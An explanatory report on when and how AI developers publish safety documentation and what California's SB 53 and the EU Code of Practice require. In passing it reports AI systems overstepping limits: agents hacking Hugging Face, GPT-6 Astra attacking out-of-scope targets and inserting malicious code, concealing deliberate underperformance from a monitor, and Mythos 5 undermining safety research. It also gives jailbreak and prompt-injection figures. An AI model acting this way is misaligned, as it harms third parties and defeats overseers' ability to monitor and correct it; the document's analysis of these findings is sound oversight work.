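# What AI developers should say about safety on launch day, and what can wait for later reports

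## What safety documents accompany an AI release, and when does each appear?

AI developers publish some safety documents on the day a model reaches its first outside users, others weeks later, and a few on a schedule unrelated to any release. The launch document is whatever safety documentation is public on that first day. The full report is the more complete safety analysis of the same model, and it may be the launch document itself or a later document.

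### The documents

The oldest type is the model card, a short structured summary of a model's uses, limits and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in a paper first posted in 2018 and published in 2019, and model developers widely adopted it. Google DeepMind still uses the name, and its *Model cards* page lists a card for nearly every model it has released, each with a single date of publication or latest update.

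A system card is longer and covers the safety testing of both a model and the safeguards around it, because people usually use a model as part of a product with filters, monitoring and connected tools. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to move, and credits Meta with formalizing the argument that risk arises in the whole system and not only in the model.

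A safety document's name is a poor guide to its contents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for their most advanced models, while Google published model cards and Microsoft published "transparency notes" that serve much the same purpose. Meta's 22 system cards, by contrast, mostly explained to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for an image classifier among the system cards for its large models.

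A safety framework is a policy, and a safety framework report applies that policy to a particular model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI includes its safety framework reports in its system cards.

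An addendum extends an existing card to a new version or product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) refers readers to the earlier GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards, which avoids repetition but means readers need both documents. A technical report, written like a research paper, describes how a model or model family works and performs, with safety as one topic among several. A risk report assesses the risks from all of a developer's models as a group.

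The developer writes all six, even where outside testers contribute findings. They differ in their readers and in what sets the date.

| Document | Main readers | What sets its date |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Engineers deciding whether and how to use the model | The model's release, then each update |
| System card | Researchers, customers and officials judging the safety testing | First access for outside users, as a rule |
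| Addendum | Readers of the original card | Release of a variant or a new product |
| Technical report | Machine-learning researchers | Completion of the paper, often after launch |
| Safety framework report | People checking the developer against its own policy | A decision about the model's capability level, usually before release |
| Risk report | People following the developer's overall risk | A recurring schedule |

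### What counts as launch

In practice, an AI model is released in stages. The developer's own staff use it first, then outside testers, then selected customers and finally the public. Weeks can pass between staff access and public release.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went through all of these stages. On 7 August, 27 days before the release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Staff were therefore already using Astra, and OpenAI considered that use hazardous enough to restrict. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), gave some early test results and left the details for the system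 card.

Astra's safety card is dated 3 September. That day, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), access opened to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defence. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". Notebookcheck reported that the rollout reached subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan a day later, but only in OpenAI's tools for coding and longer office tasks. The ordinary chat window still gave Plus subscribers the previous model, so those who only chatted could read Astra's safety card before they could use Astra.

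OpenAI released its previous family of models in two stages, each with its own system card. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, accompanied a preview that OpenAI limited to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI promised an updated card for general availability, when any customer can use a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July, and its introduction no longer mentions a limited preview.

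A developer can also call a release "experimental". Google DeepMind's list of model cards has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the company notes in a footnote that it released the model only in experimental form. People outside the company could still use it. Laws and company pledges differ on which of these moments counts as the release, and some cards appear after all of them.

### Inside the GPT-6 Astra card

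OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and begins with a seven-point summary, which OpenAI also published separately the same day as a *Safety overview* (2026). Five points describe better behaviour than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, or new protections. In the other two, OpenAI announces the Critical rating (point one) and acknowledges that Astra has become harder to monitor (point five).

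The body of the card starts with tests on harmful requests. OpenAI takes difficult conversations from real use, runs the model on them without the product's outer filters, and measures how often its responses stay within policy. It chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary traffic. It also checks whether the model refuses harmless requests, and applies stricter standards for users under 18.

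Robustness tests measure how well a model resists deliberate attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for Sol. The comparison favours the newer model because OpenAI had generated the attacks to defeat older models. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Gray Swan, a company that specializes in such attacks, estimated that an attacker allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

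The alignment chapter follows short chapters on health advice and factual errors. It covers whether the model keeps to what its users and developers intend when nobody is attacking it. One test grew out of an accident in which OpenAI's agents, while working through a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added an easier, forbidden target beside each one. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

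An outside test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had less reassuring results. UK AISI simulated a hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and UK AISI could not tell how much this explained its behavior. The seven-point summary gives readers no reason to expect these results.

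The monitorability chapter covers whether an overseer, usually another AI model, can catch misbehaviour. Much depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI instructed both Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour if Astra attempted it in earnest.

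Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, take up much of the rest. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in its ability to speed up AI research. Here too, outside results differed from internal ones. In tests by Irregular, a security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but no attack succeeded on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, had seen Astra break into the official release of a hardened browser. The closing chapter on safeguards summarizes an internal report, parts of which OpenAI withholds because they could help attackers.

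The card has also changed since launch, and is now longer and more cautious than it was on 3 September. OpenAI records the changes in a dated log at the top. On 9 September it expanded its description of the alignment tests' limits. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores, which a misconfigured test had distorted, and added an appendix on two smaller models. A week later it added another appendix, on always-on agents that run on Astra.

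### How an evaluation runs, and how long it takes

To evaluate a model, testers assemble a set of tasks, decide which version of the model to test and which tools it may use, run it on every task (often several times), grade the results and compare the score with a standard. One of the biology tests has 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes a scenario and offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it chooses every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%.

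The way refusals are graded can determine whether a model's score exceeds the expert baseline. On another biology test, which had 60 questions about practical knowledge that is rarely published, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the expert baseline of 80%. But it declined to answer many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, which was 90.00%. The lower score understates Astra's knowledge if it was withholding answers, and the higher score is an upper bound.

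Old test material causes a different problem, called contamination, because the answers may have been in the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks. But in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another it recalled from memory. So OpenAI built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, on which Astra's success rate was 31.5%. The two scores use different measures, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on perfect scores on old benchmarks.

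Tests of behaviour take more setup. To estimate how Astra would behave as a coding assistant inside the company, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, removed the last step of each conversation and had Astra generate a new one. A second AI model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then graded each result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73.

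How long this testing takes depends mostly on whether it can run in parallel. A developer can spread thousands of exam questions across many machines and have the scores within hours. Automated searches for jailbreaks can also be split up, but they take a lot of computing. One part of the effort on Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, or a little over eight days on a thousand of them. A long task for a single agent is harder to split because each step depends on the one before. In the browser test, Astra needed 29 hours to break a version that turned out to lack some protections, then 12 more to break the official release.

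Evaluations that depend on people usually take longer than automated ones, and those that involve living material take longer still. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It judged that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the time was short and partly because Astra's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. Another evaluation tests how well the model predicts mutations in viruses that infect bacteria, and the laboratory experiment behind it ran for 30 days. Wet-lab uplift studies are generally the slowest and can take weeks or longer. In these studies, people carry out real laboratory work with a model's help so that researchers can measure how much the model helps.

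Some of the slow work need not delay a release. Expert baselines and laboratory data do not depend on the model being tested, so a developer can gather them in advance and reuse them for the next model. Testing like Apollo's needs a nearly final version of the model, which may exist only shortly before release. An uplift study also needs that version if it is meant to measure the new model rather than an older one.

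OpenAI released Astra before parts of its analysis were finished, and it disclosed these gaps in the model's card. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on whether Astra attacked only targets it took to be simulated, and had not been able to finish testing how well overseers can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. OpenAI was still revising its newest biology tests, and said that further wet-lab studies might change Astra's High rating in biology.

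## How often does the safety document arrive with the model?

OpenAI and Anthropic now usually publish a safety document on the day they release a major model, even when some testing is unfinished, as it was with GPT-6 Astra. Developers did this less reliably in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a prominent model weeks before its safety document. The lags below start from the first outside access the developer announced, including limited previews.

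| Model | First announced access | First safety document | Later document | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | System card, 8 August 2024 | – | 10 to 14 weeks |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 (Pro subscribers) | System card, 25 February 2025 | – | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 (preview) | Model card, 6 pages, by 17 April 2025 | 17-page card by July 2025; technical report promised | About 3 weeks |
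| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at launch | None planned | No document |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Safety report, by 17 April 2025 | – | 1 day at most |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, by 20 August 2025 | – | 8 to 42 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Update to the GPT-5 card, same day | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | System card, same day | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – | No document |
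| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | System card, 319 pages, same day | Corrected card, 11 June 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | Preview card, same day | Updated card, 9 July 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | System card, same day | Revisions and appendices until 29 September 2026 | 0 |

Reporters are more likely to write about a missing card than one published on time, so the well-documented cases from 2025 probably make lateness look more common than it was. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no card, but that same week it published a safety report for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini within a day of their release.

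### Late and missing documents, 2024 and 2025

GPT-4o had the longest delay. OpenAI announced the model in May 2024, according to Neowin's *Inside GPT-4o*, but its *GPT‑4o System Card* is dated 8 August 2024. The card came with a scorecard of the model's risk ratings. Under its rule at the time, OpenAI could deploy only models that were rated "medium" or below after safeguards were in place. For more than two months, outsiders had no published ratings they could use to check whether GPT-4o met that rule.

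For deep research, OpenAI's agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, the lag depends on what counts as launch. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the tool's release to Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month, on 2 February. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) followed 23 days later. *Deep research System Card* (2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, notes that OpenAI was extending access that same day to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. The card was therefore on time if launch means the wider release. OpenAI writes in the card that the safety testing came before the Pro launch. If so, the delay was in writing up or publishing the results, not in the testing.

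OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a card. AllSides (2025) reported that a company spokesperson explained this to TechCrunch by saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". But Kahn and Nolan (2025) noted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI was advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks, all below the company's limit. Without new results, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit. Outsiders had already been using the model for two weeks before its release. Willison noted that it was the model behind "Quasar", an anonymous preview on OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models.

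xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in the company's catalogue of models. Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that there was still no system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a "last updated" date of 20 August, 42 days after release. An earlier version may have appeared in between, so 42 days is an upper limit. The card was xAI's first for any model, according to ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Customers had reason to want one. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its cloud service, reports that its own evaluations found the model less aligned than others it offers directly, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests.

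### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that a week later there was still no card. The spokesperson had also not said whether Google had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing.

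The six-page card came out about three weeks after the release. Google said it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made the final version of the model family fully available, and that each family would get one such report. It called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Whether it had broken them depends on what they required.

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, objected that the card lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous output from a model. He said Google might still not have finished its safety testing, or it might have finished and decided to withhold the results until general release. Outsiders could not tell which was true, but the first would be much more worrying. Bankston also saw a risk in publishing only one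 report per model family, because a version that Google later adapted for coding or cybersecurity could behave quite differently from the model in the report.

Google's reasoning would be more persuasive if the preview had been small, but anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's AI Studio, with some limits, and Google was also making it widely available to American college students. OpenAI published a card even with its GPT-5.6 preview, which was far more restricted.

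Google later expanded the card. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's grading of AI companies, describes a 17-page Google card from that summer, apparently the later version for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had eight pages on severe risks, two on other safety evaluations, and half a page on outside testing. The pages on severe risks alone were longer than the whole first card. Google also linked a separate 45-page paper on whether its models could act stealthily or recognize their own situation, and repeated its promise to publish a technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available.

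### What developers publish now

Anthropic publishes one long card at launch and keeps its wider assessment of risk in separate reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, is dated 9 June 2026. Anthropic released both that day, according to the wiki page *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. In the card, Anthropic says it publishes a system card with each major release but not necessarily a new risk report. The card is not fully self-contained. Anthropic concludes in it that safeguards make catastrophic risk from simpler chemical and biological weapons low "but still not negligible", and refers readers to the latest risk report for the reasons.

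Two later Anthropic cards follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September. If Anthropic kept to its stated practice, it released the models on those dates.

OpenAI writes a full card for a new flagship model and shorter additions for related models. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 card of August and the GPT-5.1 addendum of November, so the full account is spread over three documents. With Astra, OpenAI has instead put the additions into the original card.

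OpenAI's Pro models, which cost more and take longer to answer, are a disputed case. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card and GPT-5.4 Pro without one. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, protested that OpenAI had published no safety results for what was probably the world's best system for biological research and several other risky tasks. After readers commented, they added a correction saying that Pro is probably the same model as Thinking, with software around it that runs several lines of reasoning and selects the best.

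OpenAI had given roughly that reason for earlier Pro versions. It referred users of o3-pro to the o3 card, and in the GPT-5 card it called the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for Pro's. But it also tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology, because the extra computation can raise scores and the ordinary model was already close to the High threshold. That exception weakens the general argument, because the ordinary model's results are not enough when it is close to a threshold that extra computation could push it over. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, had made a simpler demand about o3-pro. He said OpenAI should say so if it skips a full assessment because it expects little difference.

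Google publishes many short model cards. Google DeepMind lists 16 cards in its Gemini section with dates in 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February), Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) and Gemini 4 Argon (13 October). These dates don't show whether the cards came out on time, because each is the date of the latest update. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card, for example, is dated 27 June 2025, more than two months after it was first published. A reader relying on that date would think the card came out about three months after the model instead of three weeks.

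xAI has published cards regularly since Grok 4, but their purpose has varied. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, the company reports on abuse, worrying tendencies in the model's own behaviour, and capabilities that could serve harmful ends. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers similar ground and adds harmful manipulation. In the card for Grok 4.5, however, xAI describes its primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, to show where the model is most useful.

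The available evidence on Meta and the leading Chinese developers is more about what their documents contain than when they appeared. Kahn and Nolan found that Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 was similar in length and detail to Google's six-page document. The Future of Life Institute found nothing on safety evaluations in a 22-page technical report, apparently DeepSeek's.

### Why length is a poor measure

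Page counts vary widely. The Fable 5 card has 319 pages, which Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* confirms. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, from the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, puts the next version's card at more than 200. Google's document had only 17 pages, but about ten covered safety, whereas the 22-page technical report had none on safety. Google's count also excludes a 45-page paper that the document linked to, which another developer might have included as a chapter.

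A long document can still leave readers unable to check its main results. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reported that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores, because some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. The centre found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'.

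Bad news is also easier to miss in a long document. UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test or evaluate it. Anthropic reported the result, but Simula's researchers thought it got too little prominence beneath a reassuring headline, and they noticed comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They also criticized a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Anthropic appears to have replaced it within two days. Its change log for 11 June describes a new version of its safeguard against using Fable to develop competing AI models. The new version sends such requests to an older Claude model.

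Even a long system card may contain almost nothing on some subjects. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored what OpenAI had disclosed about o3, which had a system card. Across 29 questions about training data and computing power, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. That information came from a document other than the system card.

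### What the surveys found

That scoring was part of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for disclosing a fact about how the company built, tested or distributed its main model. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The mean score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The five largest American developers in the Index apart from xAI and IBM (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were all in a middle group that averaged 36. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26.

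The fall from 58 exaggerates the decline in disclosure. The researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made others stricter. They also added xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all scored below average. Without those four, the mean would have been about 49. Still, other evidence suggests a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

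Wan and colleagues found that companies run many safety evaluations but often disclose too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. These findings concern models such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so they may not hold for cards published in 2026.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined only publicly available documents, covering five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face. It found 947 different section titles, including 97 names for the section on usage. Over 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture and test metrics. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, but it was often superficial.

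They then had three AI models search for and grade the documentation of 50 models, deciding each grade by majority vote. This cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most developers scored below 60%. The largest gap was in deception, where the 50 models lost 148 of 200 possible points.

Safety documentation is also weak for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that many safety sections warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without reporting which tests the developer ran or when the safeguards fail. Safety wording depends mainly on which company wrote the model card. A model's popularity explains less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly its developer documents it, so demand from users evidently does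 not produce better cards by itself.

The Index and the Atlas both score what a company has disclosed by the time of grading, so a card published six weeks late can score as well as one published on time. xAI ranks near the top of the Atlas but is tied for last in the Index. This is probably partly because the Index scored Grok 3, which xAI released before it had published any model card, whereas the Atlas team read the card for Grok 4.1. The surveys also emphasize different disclosures. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, while 34 of the Index's 100 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model. A developer whose card covers many safety topics in some detail can therefore do well in the Atlas but poorly in the Index if it discloses little about how it built the model.

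## What do laws and pledges require on release day?

California requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety document by the day they release a model. The European Union (EU) requires a much fuller report, but it goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary. The developer can complete that report up to three weeks after release. In the voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024, companies promised public reports without setting a date, so Google and its critics could disagree about whether the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a promise.

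### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025, and its publication duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Kilpatrick (2025). Those duties therefore did not apply to the documents that were late or missing in 2025, including those for GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

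The threshold depends on computing power, regardless of whether a model is the company's best. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Today that reason would not exempt a new model above the threshold. Outsiders often can't tell which models are above it, because developers rarely disclose their training compute and SB 53 doesn't require the report to include it.

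The report is due by the time the developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore let its own staff and outside safety testers work with a model before publishing anything. But a preview for customers is a deployment, even if there are only a few of them, and whatever the developer calls it. On this reading, OpenAI had to publish the cards that came with the limited first releases of GPT-5.6 and Astra, assuming both models were above the threshold.

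Every frontier developer must include in the report:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its own safety framework
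- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- anything else it did to follow the framework for this model

A system card or model card that contains these items is enough. The first list would fit on half a page and has almost nothing to do with safety. The second covers only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Much of a typical system card is therefore voluntary, including Astra's chapters on health advice and factual errors.

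SB 53 doesn't require any particular test. The developer writes the framework, chooses the assessments and summarizes what it found. The framework must explain how the developer reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy, so it can't easily leave them all until later. But if some tests are still running on release day, as they were with Astra, the law sets no date for publishing the remaining results. The next compulsory report comes with the next new or substantially modified model, and the framework also describes how the developer decides what counts as substantial.

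This leaves room for disputes like the one over GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out two months after the duties began. If Pro is only GPT-5.4 Thinking with extra software around it, OpenAI could argue that it deployed neither a new model nor a modified one, because SB 53 regulates models, not the software around them.

Developers may also redact a report to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not provide for official review of the redactions before publication.

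The rule on false statements probably matters more to a company with unfinished results. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer that says a test is still running therefore has little risk of breaking this rule, but one that rules out a danger before seeing the results could struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

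Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no report breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty. Large developers can also incur it by failing to follow their own frameworks, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable when a large developer writes it into its framework.

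### The first alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has used that last provision at least twice to accuse OpenAI of apparent breaches. Both accusations concerned what the company's framework required, and both times OpenAI had published a card with the model.

Fortune (2026) reported the first accusation in February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* is the system card for a coding model, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Midas argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at this rating against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its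 intent in the card.

That reply suggests a possible loophole in SB 53. The law requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could avoid that duty if it could narrow a safeguard by saying in a system card that it had always meant the narrower version. But if the wording really was unclear, it was better for readers to learn OpenAI's interpretation at launch than months later.

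The second accusation concerned Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* on 14 September that, according to Midas, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so. Astra's card covers alignment and monitoring at length, but test results alone are not a risk assessment, which would use them to judge how likely a loss of control is, how bad it could be and whether the safeguards are adequate. If Midas is right, OpenAI published a very long document on time but omitted something the law required.

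In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk. Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than SB 53 and doesn't depend on it. A developer's lawyers therefore have to consider more than the disclosure law when they review its safety statements.

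OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants the law to be stricter. Fortune (2026) reported the company's call for changes in August, a month after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

Other states have passed laws too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois. All three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that releases the same model nationwide will probably prefer to write one document that satisfies every state.

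### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice and following it, and those that don't sign must comply in some other way. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

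That chapter, which is reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the EU market. The developer must give the European Commission's AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on sale, with only the redactions that national security laws require. A preview limited to partners outside Europe would not trigger this duty, but it could trigger California's.

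However, the developer may send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report "without delay". The Code specifies which parts of the full report the interim report must contain.

| Part of the Model Report | What it covers | Can it wait 15 business days? |
|---|---|---|
| Model description (Measure 7.1) | Design, training, versions, expected uses and intended behaviour, including the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything | Yes |
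| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | Why the risks are acceptable and with what safety margin, what could change that conclusion, and how the company decided to go ahead | No |
| Evidence and safeguards (7.3) | All relevant test results and methods, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per test, the protections and their limits, and plans for the next six months | Yes |
| Outside reports (7.4) | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or the justification for using no outside evaluator | Yes |
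| Changes to the risk landscape (7.5) | Developments that affect how well companies can assess or reduce risk, such as reasoning that people find harder to read | No |

The AI Office therefore gets the developer's conclusion and argument first and most of the evidence later. OpenAI's finding that Astra had become harder to monitor would belong in the interim report, because it affects how much anyone can rely on monitoring as a safeguard. The full results of Astra's biology tests could come later, but OpenAI would have to explain immediately why it considered the biological risk acceptable.

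The developer can use the extra time to complete the report, but not to finish the risk assessment. Elsewhere in the Code, signatories promise to carry out a full assessment before placing a model on the market, and to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. They also have to give a "detailed justification" in the interim report, which would be hard to write without the main results. These requirements constrain a company that wants to release first and test afterwards. But for three weeks the AI Office may have to judge the justification without the test results, while people are already using the model.

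After release, the Code requires a developer to update the Model Report within a "reasonable amount of time" if it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must complete the new assessment and the update before the changed model goes on the market. It must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and a change log that explains what the developer changed and why.

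These rules partly address Kevin Bankston's objection to Google's plan for one report per model family. The Code allows a joint report for several models only if readers could not understand one model's assessment without the others. A company that adapts a model for coding or cybersecurity would have to consider whether the original justification still holds.

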